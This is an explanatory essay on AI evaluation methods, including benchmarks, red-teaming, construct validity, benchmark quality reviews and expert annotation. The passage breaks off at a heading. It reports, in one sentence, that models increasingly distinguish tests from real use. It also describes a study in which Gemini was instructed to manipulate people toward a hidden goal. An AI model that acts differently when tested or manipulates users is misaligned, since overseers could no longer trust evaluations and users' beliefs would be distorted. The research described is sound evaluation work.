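# Evaluating general-purpose AI from development to deployment, and keeping the tests valid as capabilities change

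## What lifecycle evaluation is and why its tests need upkeep

Lifecycle evaluation means testing an AI system while a developer plans and trains it, before release, and for as long as people use it. It matters most for general-purpose AI, meaning a model, or a system around a model, that can competently do many different tasks and that companies can build into many products. The large language models behind chatbots are the best-known example.

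General-purpose AI is hard to test because it has no single job to test against. Software that scores loan applications can be tested on loan applications, but a language model may draft letters, debug code and answer medical questions. Evaluators therefore test broad abilities such as reasoning or linguistic understanding, and expect the scores to carry over to real tasks. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) calls the link between these abilities and real tasks "often quite tenuous". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence for policymakers, uses the term "evaluation gap" for the same problem, in which pre-release results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the world.

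It also matters whether a tester has tested a model or a system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. The extra parts change the results. A filter can block a harmful answer that the model alone would give, and a search tool can supply a fact that the model lacks. Different organisations often supply the parts, so *Measuring What Matters* (2025) recommends working out which components a test covers and who is responsible for each. A shop that builds a customer-service chatbot on another company's model can't assume that company's test scores apply to its chatbot.

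### The stages from planning to withdrawal

Bengio and colleagues divide development into six stages, which overlap in practice. Planning and withdrawal extend the sequence at either end.

1. Planning: the developer decides what to build and which risks to look for.
2. Data collection and curation: workers gather, clean and filter the training material.
3. Pre-training: over weeks or months, the model picks up general patterns from billions or trillions of examples.
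4. Post-training: developers refine the resulting "base model", for instance by rewarding good outputs, and alternate between training and testing until the results meet their specification.
5. System integration: developers join the model to an interface, filters and tools.
6. Deployment and release: the system goes to staff, customers or the public, or the developer publishes the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) for anyone to download.
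7. Monitoring and updates: developers study how the system performs in use and fix what goes wrong.
8. Withdrawal: the developer or deployer suspends the system or retires it. This option disappears once the weights are public, because nobody can recall the copies.

### The main kinds of instrument

An evaluation instrument is any repeatable procedure that turns observations of an AI system into a measurement. Five kinds do most of the work.

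A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models. Each task has an intended outcome, so a computer can often mark the answers and developers can rerun the test every time the model changes. Benchmarks are cheap compared with trials with people, but their cost is no longer trivial. Older language benchmarks ran on a laptop within a few hours. In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) report that one run of HELM, a Stanford suite of benchmarks, on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and used 20,000 hours of chip time for the open ones.

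Red-teaming is a structured attempt to make a system misbehave, in order to find harmful capabilities or outputs. The attackers can change tactics as they go. *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues, 2024) describes how people testing Google DeepMind's Gemini adapted to its replies during a conversation and so found failures specific to that model. Red-teaming exercises are harder to compare with one another because the tactics can vary.

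An uplift study is a controlled trial that compares what people achieve with and without AI help. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes human-subject evaluations of this type, in which researchers treat the AI's assistance as an "intervention" and measure its effect, much as a medical trial does with a drug.

In a field test, evaluators observe the system where people will use it, such as in a hospital ward. This is useful mainly because people often use a tool in ways its designers did not intend.

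Monitoring continues after release and collects usage data, complaints and incident reports. In medicine, for example, reports to a US vaccine incident database helped to reveal heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination. Health authorities then issued a warning and adjusted the dosage advice for males aged 12 to 17, the group most at risk.

These instruments work better in combination. *CIRCLE* (2026) proposes a six-stage cycle for evaluation in real settings. The cycle starts with asking stakeholders what matters to them, includes red-teaming at the third stage, and ends with long-term monitoring.

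### Three layers of evaluation

Laura Weidinger, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has led three papers on how to organise AI evaluation, in 2023, 2024 and 2025. The first, *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), sorts evaluations into three layers by what they examine. The capability layer covers the AI system and its technical parts, including its training data and outputs. The human interaction layer covers the people who use the system or encounter its outputs. The systemic impact layer covers the institutions, economy and natural environment around it.

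Misinformation is their running example. A capability test can count how often a system produces false statements. Whether people believe those statements depends on the reader, the setting, and whether the application labels its content clearly, so researchers have to study people. Whether the statements then erode public trust depends on factors such as the strength of fact-checking institutions, which studies of individual users can't measure. A system that does fairly well on the capability test could still cause a lot of harm because so many people rely on it, while one that does badly could cause little.

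The idea comes from safety engineering, where practitioners learned that checking each component on its own misses failures that arise when components and people interact. The layers overlap. Red-teaming normally counts as a capability test, but researchers also learn something about human interaction when they study how hard it is for an attacker to misuse the system. The layers also don't follow the order of the stages, since an economist can study the effects of a comparable older technology before a new model exists.

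In practice, evaluators have concentrated on the first layer. According to figures that Weidinger and colleagues cite in their 2025 paper, less than 6% of evaluations of generative AI up to December 2023 took account of human–AI interaction, and less than 10% considered wider context. These figures are now old, but they fit the incentives, since a benchmark gives a developer an answer faster than a long study of users does.

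### When to test, and who may see the questions

A developer that can afford only one thorough evaluation has good reason to do it early, while it can still change course. Inspecting the training data or a small trial model may show that the data are unsuitable before anyone has paid for the full training run. In safety engineering, the cost of fixing a hazard also tends to rise steeply as a system ages. But an early test provides little evidence about harm, because nobody yet knows who will use the product or for what. A late evaluation provides much better evidence, but by then the developer, the customers and everyone else have already committed themselves.

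This is Collingridge's dilemma, named after David Collingridge, who wrote about the social control of technology in the early 1980s. In their 2023 paper, Weidinger and colleagues note that the dilemma is somewhat weaker for software, though still present, because a developer can update a system after release at some cost. They propose testing at several points, including after deployment, and accepting that each point supplies a different kind of information.

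Developers who run the same test every week will adjust the model until its score goes up, a practice the field calls "hill-climbing". This is a fine way to build a better model, but it makes the score less reliable as evidence that the model is safe, because the score can rise without the model becoming safer. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which states that a measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure.

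The 2023 paper separates development evaluations, which developers use to improve a model, from assurance evaluations, which decision-makers use to judge whether it is safe enough. Developers should not see the assurance tests or be able to reconstruct them, and the people who judge the model should not be the ones who built it. Google DeepMind applied a version of this to Gemini. Weidinger and colleagues reported in 2024 that development teams could run safety tests regularly to guide their work, while the assurance tests used prompts those teams could not see, covered critical safety categories, and took place before the decision on public release.

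Keeping prompts hidden helps prevent developers from tailoring models to the test. Hidden prompts do less to address the problem of a company's staff judging its own product, so the 2023 paper also argues for independent evaluators. Google DeepMind brought in outside groups for Gemini. Secrecy also makes it harder for other researchers to find mistakes in a test. As a partial remedy, the 2024 paper proposes infrastructure that would let third parties examine a benchmark without passing its contents to model developers.

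### Why the tests need upkeep

An assurance test can become outdated even if it stays secret. Weidinger and colleagues (2025) draw on fields such as medicine and car safety to identify three properties that would make AI evaluation a mature science. Metrics should track real-world performance, researchers should refine those metrics repeatedly, and evaluation needs institutions and shared norms, backed by funding, like those the Food and Drug Administration provides for American medicines.

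One reason revision ranks alongside the other two is that people's idea of what they want to measure changes as they learn. Early car-safety work focused on driver error. Deaths kept rising, so attention moved to the car's design and "crashworthiness", which in Europe later came to include the safety of pedestrians and cyclists. Without revision, even a precise crash test would have kept measuring an outdated idea of safety.

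Monitoring models in use also exposes gaps in tests. The 2025 paper gives the example of AI-written code that runs correctly but that users often misunderstand and misapply. A benchmark that only checks whether code runs would miss this problem. Once monitoring has revealed it, researchers can add a test of whether people can read the code, and run that test on the next model before release.

AI testers face problems that car testers mostly don't. Test questions and answers leak into training data (known as contamination), and a model may then score well from memory. According to Bengio and colleagues, models have also become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so a good result may only show how a model behaves when tested. Models also improve so fast that a hard test can become easy within months.

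FrontierMath shows how fast scores on a new test can rise. It is a collection of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI progress. When Tier 4, its hardest part, launched in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. Scores rose several-fold in the following months. If they keep rising like this, the test will become saturated, meaning that the best models will score too close to the ceiling for it to reliably distinguish between them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists FrontierMath among promising methods because its designers meant it to resist saturation "far longer than conventional benchmarks", though even this would only delay saturation.

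A small test can also have a narrow useful range, because it separates strong models well only when their scores aren't close to zero or the maximum. Tier 4 began with 50 problems, so a score of 5% meant two or three solutions, and one lucky answer could have changed the ranking. Rankings are also unreliable near the maximum score, where the best models differ by only a problem or two.

Expert judgement is a poor guide to when models will master a hard test. Writing on the first *International AI Safety Report* ended on 5 December 2024. Before the report was published in January, OpenAI shared early results for its o3 model, and the report's chair had to add a note. In it, Bengio (2025) wrote that o3 had achieved a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, himself included, had until recently thought out of reach.

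It seems safer, then, to plan for upkeep when designing the test. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for how to report evaluations, asks for a record of versions and changes, a named owner, and a plan for updating or retiring the test. It also asks which events should trigger a review, such as saturation or contamination. A review doesn't have to lead to retiring the test. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that a test models once mostly failed can be used to catch regressions once they pass nearly all of it, because a sudden drop well below 100% in a new version means something has broken.

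### Safety-washing and techno-solutionism

Good maintenance keeps a test informative, but people can still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

Safety-washing means presenting capability gains, or uninformative test results, as progress in safety. Suppose a company calls a new model its safest yet and cites a higher score on a science exam. The score shows that the model knows more science, which is a capability gain, but not whether it will refuse to help someone make a poison. The extra knowledge might also make its help more useful. The claim can be safety-washing even if the people making it believe it. Companies have good commercial reasons to present capability gains as safety gains, and Weidinger and colleagues noted in 2025 that static benchmarks already appear in marketing material for new models.

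Techno-solutionism means treating a social or political problem as one that a technical tool can solve, which in evaluation means a better test. Suppose a city wants a chatbot to decide appeals from people who have lost their housing benefit. Engineers can and should measure how often its decisions match those of experienced officials. But a match rate of 99% would not establish whether a person facing eviction is owed a hearing before a human. A larger test set won't answer that question either, because it is about rights and who holds power over whom.

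Even deciding how many errors the city should tolerate means choosing whose losses count. Weidinger and colleagues argued in 2023 that thresholds for "safe enough" need to come from a legitimate process, such as a democratic institution or a deliberation centred on the people the system may affect. The city's engineers could tell such a body how often the chatbot makes errors and whom they hurt, but they have no special authority to decide whether the rate is acceptable.

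## Deciding what to measure and turning it into a test

Nobody can observe a model's "reasoning" or "honesty" directly, and people disagree about what these words mean. An evaluator has to pick a meaning and find something observable that reflects it. Psychologists call such a quality a construct. Social scientists have measured constructs such as ideology and democracy for over fifty years. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that AI evaluators should learn from the methods social scientists use.

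### Four levels between an idea and a score

Their framework adapts one that the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier published in 2001. A company that wants to know how often its chatbot demeans social groups, for example, would work through four levels.

1. The background concept is everything people might mean by the term. Here that includes every social group and every way of demeaning one. At this level the company settles only the topic and its reason for measuring it.
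2. The systematized concept is one explicit definition, tied to things that somebody could observe. The company chooses the groups, say women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. It lists the patterns of language that count, such as likening a group to animals or to a disease, and decides how to combine them, for instance by adding up the occurrences.
3. The measurement instrument is the procedure that produces the scores. The company decides who or what will spot the patterns (linguists, members of the groups, crowdworkers or a trained classifier). If it uses people, it writes them instructions with examples and counterexamples, and runs pilots to find ambiguities.
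4. The instance-level measurements are the individual results, such as a count for each chatbot reply. To get them, the company must choose which replies to examine. A sample of replies about programming would reveal little about how the chatbot discusses immigration.

Keeping the definition separate from the instrument makes errors easier to diagnose. A person with a disability might point out, without reading any code, that the list omits the habit of calling disabled people "inspirational", which would require a new definition. An auditor might find a bug that drops one pattern from the total, which would require only a software fix.

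Sometimes two definitions conflict. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) give the example of hate speech in an earlier version of the argument, *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*. Some people mean speech that promotes violence, and others mean speech that denies the basic standing of vulnerable groups. A post arguing that a minority should lose the vote could deny that group's standing without promoting violence. Evaluators therefore need a definition before they can judge whether a test measures hate speech well.

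### Skipping the definition

According to Wallach and colleagues, AI researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instrument. Two widely used benchmarks of stereotyping, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, start from broad definitions of a stereotype and rely on crowdworkers, who had to fill the gaps with their own ideas. The crowdworkers could disagree, for example, about whether a factually true generalisation about a group is a stereotype. This makes it hard to tell what a higher or lower score means.

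Maths benchmarks have a milder version of this problem. The MATH paper describes its benchmark in terms of problem-solving, while the FrontierMath paper refers to AI's potential contributions to mathematical research. Both are reasonable to measure, but a company that reports either score as "mathematical reasoning" makes them sound interchangeable. Some maths scores also correlate with how often particular numbers appear in a model's training data, which shouldn't matter much to a system that can reason.

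Small choices can also have legal consequences. Suppose a publisher wants to know how often a model reproduces its training data nearly word for word. Someone has to decide how long a passage must be to count, such as 30 or 50 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and whether a close translation counts. Two laboratories could choose differently, report different rates for the same model, and both be right by their own definitions. A court hearing a copyright claim would need to know which definition each laboratory had used.

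### Harmful manipulation under two definitions

Manipulation illustrates all four levels well because people disagree about whether an attempt must succeed to count. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested both whether Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro attempted manipulation and whether it succeeded, in nine studies with 10,101 participants in the US, the UK and India.

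The background concept, manipulation, overlaps with persuasion, deception, coercion and nudging. Under a process definition, manipulation means influencing people by bypassing their capacity to reason, and it wrongs them even if it doesn't change what they believe or do. Under an outcome definition, it matters only if people end up believing or doing something that harms them. European law leans towards the outcome definition. Article 5 of the EU AI Act prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities where they cause, or are likely to cause, "significant harm".

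| Level | Process definition | Outcome definition |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything people mean by "harmful manipulation" | The same |
| Systematized concept | Influence that bypasses reasoning, observable as eight kinds of cue | Influence that changes beliefs or actions to a person's detriment |
| Measurement instrument | A language model reads each response and labels the cues | Participants report their views and make choices after a chat or after reading cards |
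| Instance-level measurements | Cue or no cue, for each response | Changed or unchanged, for each participant |

The eight cues are appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning an out-group, making people doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. The score is the share of responses with at least one cue. The researchers calculated it only for conversations about public policy, because they had checked the labelling model only on that subject.

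Measuring outcomes takes more work. In the policy study, participants rated their support for a proposal, such as letting the police use live facial recognition, from 0 to 100. Some then exchanged at least five messages with the model, which argued for one side. Others turned over cards with one-sided arguments. Everyone then gave a new rating and said whether they would sign a petition and whether they would donate part of their bonus ($3 in the US). A change from 30 to 60 after arguments in favour counted as a "flip", and a change from 60 to 90 counted as a strengthened belief.

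The researchers scored the outcomes with odds ratios:

odds ratio = [p(chat) / (1 − p(chat))] ÷ [p(cards) / (1 − p(cards))]

Here p(chat) is the share of chat participants who changed in a given way, and p(cards) is the same share among those who read the cards. If 40% of the chat group and 25% of the card group changed that way, the odds would be about 0.67 and 0.33, and the ratio would be 2. A ratio of 1 would mean that the change was equally common in both groups.

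One set of instructions told the model to use manipulative cues in pursuit of a hidden goal. The other gave it the same goal but told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation. The model used manipulative cues in 30.3% of responses under the first set and 8.8% under the second. But on public policy, it changed beliefs and won support for petitions significantly more often than the cards did under both sets, with no significant difference between the two.

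Suppose a regulator allows cues in at most 10% of responses. Under the milder instructions, the model passes. It would fail, with the same instructions, if the regulator instead failed any model that shifts people's policy views more than the cards do. Another model could fail the first test but pass the second, if it appealed often to guilt and fear but put people off and changed nobody's mind. In the study, appeals to fear and guilt were among the most common cues, and people were less likely to come round to the model's view in conversations that contained them. This is only a correlation, and the researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons they made.

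Each score has weaknesses. The outcome score includes people whom the model persuaded with good arguments, which is why the researchers call it "persuasive efficacy". They couldn't ethically cause real harm, so participants risked little more than a small bonus. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model would breach Article 5. The score also depends on how convincing the cards are. In the health study, where participants chose between invented food supplements, the cards were written as focus-group reviews and worked unusually well, which may partly explain why the model seemed less effective there.

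A single overall manipulation score is not enough, because results vary by topic, country and task. Gemini was most effective at manipulation on financial choices, less so on policy and least on health. Outcomes in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) compared several models and found that their manipulation rankings on one task did not carry over to another.

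### Four checks on validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure. Researchers have no answer key to check a test of manipulation against, so they gather several kinds of evidence.

A test has content validity if it covers the important parts of the concept and leaves out everything else. Akbulut and colleagues chose their eight cues with the help of experts in fields such as psychology and political science. But a model might flatter users into agreeing with it without producing any of the eight. If flattery can be manipulative, the definition has a gap that more accurate labelling wouldn't close.

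If two instruments measure the same thing, their results should agree, which is called convergent validity. The labelling model matched the judgement of outside experts on about 95% of clear examples. On harder cases, which an earlier version of the model had flagged as containing cues, it matched human labels only 57% of the time. This suggests that the cue rate is less trustworthy for subtle manipulation, but it doesn't mean that 43% of all the labels are wrong, because these cases were deliberately difficult.

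Discriminant validity, by contrast, requires that a test not agree too closely with measures of something else. A measure of demeaning text would be poor if it only detected hostility, since a reply can be rude without demeaning any social group. The outcome score for manipulation does poorly on this requirement because it also rises with honest persuasion.

A test has predictive validity if its scores help forecast something outside the test that should be related to them. Akbulut and colleagues had hoped that counting cues might predict changes in belief, giving developers a cheap substitute for studies with thousands of people. The results don't support that use, because some cues were associated with more change and others with less. Under a process definition, the cue rate may still be a good measure, because using the cues is itself the harm.

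Wallach and colleagues list three more checks. Face validity means that the test looks reasonable, and hypothesis validity means that its results confirm what researchers already know about the concept. Consequential validity is about the effects of using the test. For example, a company that suppresses every output its test flags as demeaning might also block replies that help members of a group write about their own lives. The differences between India and the other two countries show why researchers need to repeat the checks when they use a test in a new setting.

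### The latent factor model

With scores from enough models, researchers can check convergent and discriminant validity statistically. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis, starts from a standard tool of psychology, the latent factor model:

x = Lf + e

- x is the list of one AI model's scores on p benchmarks.
- f is the list of that model's levels on k hidden abilities, or "factors", where k is smaller than p.
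- L is a table of "loadings" with p rows and k columns. Each entry gives how strongly one benchmark depends on one factor.
- e is the list of errors, one for each benchmark. It covers whatever the factors don't explain, such as confusing wording or a wrong answer key.

Researchers know only x, so they estimate the loadings from how scores rise and fall together across many models. Two benchmarks meant to measure maths should both have positive loadings on the same factor (the convergent condition). A geography benchmark should have a smaller loading on that factor than either maths benchmark (the discriminant condition).

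An invented example shows the pattern to look for. Suppose maths tests A and B have loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 on a maths factor and zero on a geography factor. A geography test has a loading of 0.8 on the geography factor and zero on the maths factor. The two factors have a correlation of 0.25, because models that are good at one tend to be slightly better at the other. If every quantity is on a standard scale and the errors are unrelated, the scores will have these correlations, where 1 means that two sets of scores move together perfectly and 0 means that they have no linear relationship:

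| | Maths test A | Maths test B | Geography test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths test A | 1 | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| Maths test B | 0.72 | 1 | 0.16 |
| Geography test | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1 |

The correlation of 0.72 between the two maths tests is the product of their loadings, 0.9 × 0.8, and is evidence of convergent validity. The correlations with geography are low because they also include the weak link between the factors (0.9 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.18). Their low values are evidence of discriminant validity. If all three correlations were about 0.7, there would be little reason to think the maths tests measured anything specific to maths.

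Real benchmark scores are closer to that worrying case. Kearns analysed 4,395 openly available models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language puzzles. The average correlation across all pairs of tasks was 0.64, so models that did well on one task tended to do well on most of the others. The correlation was 0.93 for two tasks that involve recalling details from a list, but only 0.11 for a task about sports and a logic puzzle about liars.

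Model size explains part of this, because larger models do better at nearly everything. When Kearns removed the part of each score that size could predict, the average correlation fell to 0.48. A basic latent factor model, fitted without data on size, produced one dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. Its values rose with model size, so a researcher who named it "general reasoning" might largely be measuring size. Safety scores can have the same problem if they rise with general capability.

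Kearns's remedy is to let size influence the factors and to relate ability to scores with an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. With these changes, two large factors replaced the single dominant one, explaining 41% and 36% of the shared variation. The curve seems to have caused most of this change, because a version with the curve but without size gave almost the same split (41% and 37%). The new model also predicted scores on tasks that weren't used to fit it with a smaller average error than a rival method, but the difference was not statistically significant.

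These methods are useful for finding benchmarks that don't measure anything distinct, but they don't show what the factors they find represent. Someone who wants to call a factor "reasoning" still needs a definition of reasoning and an argument that the tasks fit it. The sample of models may also be biased, because developers may release only the models that did well in their own tests.

### How well existing benchmarks do

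Most benchmarks have had much less scrutiny than this. *Measuring What Matters*, by Andrew Bean of the University of Oxford and colleagues, is a systematic review of how benchmark designers justify their tests. The team began with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini, a small language model, screened out clearly unsuitable articles, leaving 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read those and kept the 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark and reported how language models performed on it.

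The reviewers used a standard questionnaire to record, for each article, what the benchmark's creators wanted to measure, which tasks they used, how they scored the answers, and what they claimed on that basis.

| Practice | Share of the 445 articles |
|---|---|
| Define what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Present evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compare with other benchmarks of similar abilities | 35.2% |
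| Compare with human performance | 32.4% |
| Use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Use complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Of the articles that gave a definition, 47.8% defined something whose meaning is contested, such as "harmlessness", so the top figure is less reassuring than it looks. Most of the articles also lacked statistical analysis, which is probably the easiest fault to fix. For example, if two models score 71% and 73% on a test with 200 questions, each score has a standard error of about three percentage points, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

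The review has limits. Only 46 articles had two full reviews, and agreement between the reviewers was moderate, at 0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, including some influential ones. The reviewers recorded whether an article offered evidence of validity, but that evidence may have been weak.

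Bean and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist for benchmark designers:

1. Define the phenomenon, state what the definition leaves out, and measure its components separately.
2. Measure only that phenomenon. If answers must follow a strict format, for example, check whether models are failing on the format.
3. Choose tasks that represent the whole range. AIME, a maths competition that bans calculators, uses numbers that are easy to work with, so scores on it may not predict how a model handles larger ones.
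4. Acknowledge the limits of any data taken from older tests.
5. Prepare for contamination, for instance by keeping some questions back.
6. Use statistical methods to compare models.
7. Analyse the errors, to see whether models fail for the reasons the test is supposed to detect.
8. Justify the test's construct validity, including the choice of tasks and scoring.

Bean and colleagues tried the checklist on GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems. Its creators did well to write new questions, explain what the questions involved, and report results over repeated runs, but they didn't analyse errors. Models also do significantly worse on fresh questions of the same kind, probably because of contamination. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is generally valid as a test of school maths, but they are more doubtful about treating its scores as evidence of logical reasoning in general.

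### Whether to wait for a good definition

All this takes time. Agreeing on a definition could take longer than a model stays in service, and a developer may have only a few weeks before a release. A crude test that catches an obvious danger before then could do more good than a careful one that arrives after millions of people have started using the model.

This is a strong objection. Wallach and colleagues answer a related one, that current evaluations "kind of work" and everyone uses them. They reply that tests of this quality are no longer good enough now that people use AI in so many real settings. That is a fair criticism of the tests, but it doesn't help a developer who has nothing better to use at the time.

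A better reply draws on their account of how the levels fit together, which lets designers start with a provisional definition, build a test, and revise the definition if the test turns out to be too expensive or impractical. So a developer in a hurry doesn't have to choose between a rough test and a perfect definition. For manipulation, a first version could be a single page that lists the cues, gives an example of each, and states that nobody has yet measured the effect on users. Writing that page takes much less work than building the test, and it lets other people see what to improve.

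Revising a definition is risky because teams tend to favour whatever is cheap to count. A team that can't afford thousands of participants might quietly redefine manipulation as the use of cues, even though Akbulut and colleagues found that cues don't reliably predict the effect on people. The team should at least publish the change and label each score with the version of the definition used, since a score might fall only because the definition changed.

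A test can reasonably be rougher when less depends on its result. Wallach and colleagues recommend a higher standard of evidence for high-stakes uses. A quick count of cues may be good enough to decide which model to study first, but it would be a poor basis for assuring the public that a model doesn't manipulate people.

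## Bringing domain experts and social scientists into the design

People who build AI tests tend to come from machine learning. They may not know whether the answer listed for a virology question is correct, or what a patient would be afraid to type into a chatbot. Kahn and Kohli (2024), in *Provocation on Expertise in Social Impact Evaluations of Generative AI (and Beyond)*, distinguish two groups who can help. Domain experts have training in a field such as law, history or data science. Experiential experts have lived with a harm or in a particular setting, or are close to someone who has.

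Kahn and Kohli compare this to designing an aeroplane. Structural engineers should decide how strong the plane must be, passengers should judge whether the cabin is comfortable, and neither group should do the other's job.

### Who does what

Social scientists are domain experts too, but their work on a test differs from that of physicians or virologists. The table shows who does what in a hypothetical test of a chatbot that tells people whether to see a doctor.

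| Task | Who leads | What they would do |
|---|---|---|
| Define contested concepts | Social scientists | Decide what "fair treatment" of patients means and what would count as evidence of it |
| Identify harms | Experiential experts | Point out that relatives who share a phone can read the conversation |
| Write and check questions | Physicians | Write the cases, agree on the right advice and correct errors |
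| Set the difficulty | Physicians | Take the test themselves, to provide a human score for comparison |
| Choose the sample | Social scientists | Make sure the cases include people who are old, poor or writing in a second language |
| Run surveys and interviews | Social scientists | Find out whether users understand the advice and follow it |
| Study effects on groups | Social scientists | Compare the advice that men and women get for the same symptoms |
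| Interpret the score | Physicians, with patients | Judge how much harm the errors would do |

Comparing an AI model with human experts can change how its score looks. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for 13 AI models on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory troubleshooting with dangerous viruses. Every model beat the human expert score of 31%, which came from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. The models scored between 48.3% and 61%, which would look low without that comparison.

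Physicians can also change what counts as an error. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of medical advice based on real questions that doctors sent to specialists. Physicians rated the harm of bad advice and also the harm of leaving out something the patient needed, which a programmer might not have counted. Such omissions made up more than 80% of the AI systems' severe errors. The team also found that doing nothing could cause severe harm in 37% of cases, compared with 2.9% to 24.6% for individual models.

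Social scientists study what people do with a system once they have it. *AI Governance Needs Sociotechnical Expertise*, a brief by Oduro and Kneese from the research institute Data & Society, describes two crashes involving self-driving cars. Investigators found that the cars had suitable safety features, but the human operators rarely used them or used them hesitantly. A test of the features alone would have missed this. The brief also describes large audits of the American housing market, in which researchers worked with community organisations and uncovered discrimination against Black buyers and tenants. Housing approval now often involves algorithms, and the same methods could help test them.

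Kahn's interviews in Togo show what experiential experts add. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Togo's government used machine learning and mobile-phone metadata to decide who qualified for cash payments. Privacy and development specialists had written about surveillance, consent and the risk that someone could re-identify people in the data. The people Kahn interviewed in rural villages worried more about what a spouse, the household or the neighbours might learn.

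In a study of data privacy, researchers first asked villagers to imagine good and bad uses of phone data, and often got blank stares. The villagers had plenty to say once the researchers used pictures and stories to explain what the data could reveal, and asked how they would feel if their spouse or village saw it. The lesson probably carries over to generative AI. A privacy benchmark that only checks whether a model repeats its training data would miss what one family member could learn from another's chats.

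### The virology questions in MMLU

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is an older multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects. Students helped collect its questions from free online sources. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 100 random questions from each subject. The experts first checked whether the question and options were clear, then whether exactly one option was right, and finally whether the answer key matched.

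Gema and colleagues found errors in 57% of the test's virology questions. In 33%, the answer key was wrong. One faulty question included the suggestion to send the American army to West Africa to prevent Ebola outbreaks. Virology was by far the worst subject, but they estimate that 6.49% of questions across the whole test contain errors.

The errors in the questions made these models appear to know much less about viruses than they did. Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, scored 57% on virology with the faulty questions included and 93% without them. Removing those questions also moved it from eighth place to joint first among the ten models compared.

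Many of the wrong answers belong to simple questions, such as one about what a pandemic is, and Gema and colleagues suspect that errors were introduced when the questions were copied from a textbook. The wrong answers are therefore weak evidence that the question writers didn't understand virology, and the case mainly supports having an expert check the finished test. The 57% figure is somewhat uncertain, since the checkers' agreement on virology was 0.67 out of 1, after allowing for chance.

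Other subjects have problems that a specialist would probably notice. The law questions assume American law without saying so, and the accounting questions assume American practice. A lawyer would want to know which country a question was about and whether the law had changed since the question was written.

### What it takes to involve physicians

In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined whether AI models give different medical advice when only the patient's gender or tone changes. They recruited ten physicians, with an average of 12 years of experience, through Centaur Labs, a medical annotation platform. The seven from the United States earned $200 an hour, and the other three earned $125.

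For each case, a physician decided whether the patient could manage at home, whether they needed to see someone in person, and whether they needed a test or referral. Three physicians read each original case independently, and the majority vote became the correct answer. No physician saw two versions of the same case. In all, the physicians produced 7,356 annotations.

The physicians matched the majority vote 90.5% of the time on average, which makes their agreement look stronger than it was. When three people vote on a yes-or-no question, at least two must be in the majority, so the average can't fall below about 67% if the majority is taken from those same three votes. On that assumption, one of the three physicians dissented on more than a quarter of the decisions.

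GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored slightly higher than the physicians on the original cases, at 91.7%, but lost about ten percentage points when the patient's message became more emotional or colloquial. To check whether the rewording had changed the medical facts, the researchers looked only at cases where the physicians' majority decision stayed the same. In those cases, the physicians' accuracy changed by 0.8 points on average across all types of rewording, while GPT-4o's fell by 3.6 and DeepSeek-R1-32B's by 14.2. Without physicians to read the reworded cases, it would have been much harder to attribute the drop in accuracy to the models.

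If each annotation took two minutes, the whole set would have taken about 245 hours and cost between $31,000 and $49,000. That is a lot for a small university group, but similar to the fees for running HELM on commercial models in 2022.

Smaller projects can cost far less. *Decide less, communicate more* (2025), a study of medical fact-checking, advertised on the freelance site Upwork and received 117 proposals. Over four weeks, it gave 19 candidates a sample task, shortlisted seven for interview and hired five. They earned $22 to $35 an hour and took about 20 minutes per claim, for a total cost of $1,432.20. *DeepFact* (2026), a benchmark for checking AI-written research reports, needed more than 400 hours at about $30 an hour, or roughly $12,000.

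Such varied pay suggests that teams mean different things by "expert." *M2-Verify* (2026), a benchmark of scientific claims, recruited 92 "domain experts" from Prolific, a site for survey participants, by filtering for graduate degrees, and paid them an average of $14 an hour. Someone with a nursing degree may be able to check a claim against a chart, but that doesn't qualify them to judge a cardiologist's treatment plan. Seniority isn't always an advantage either. The DeepFact team chose PhD students because professors had often been less attentive to fine detail in its pilots.

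### When experts disagree

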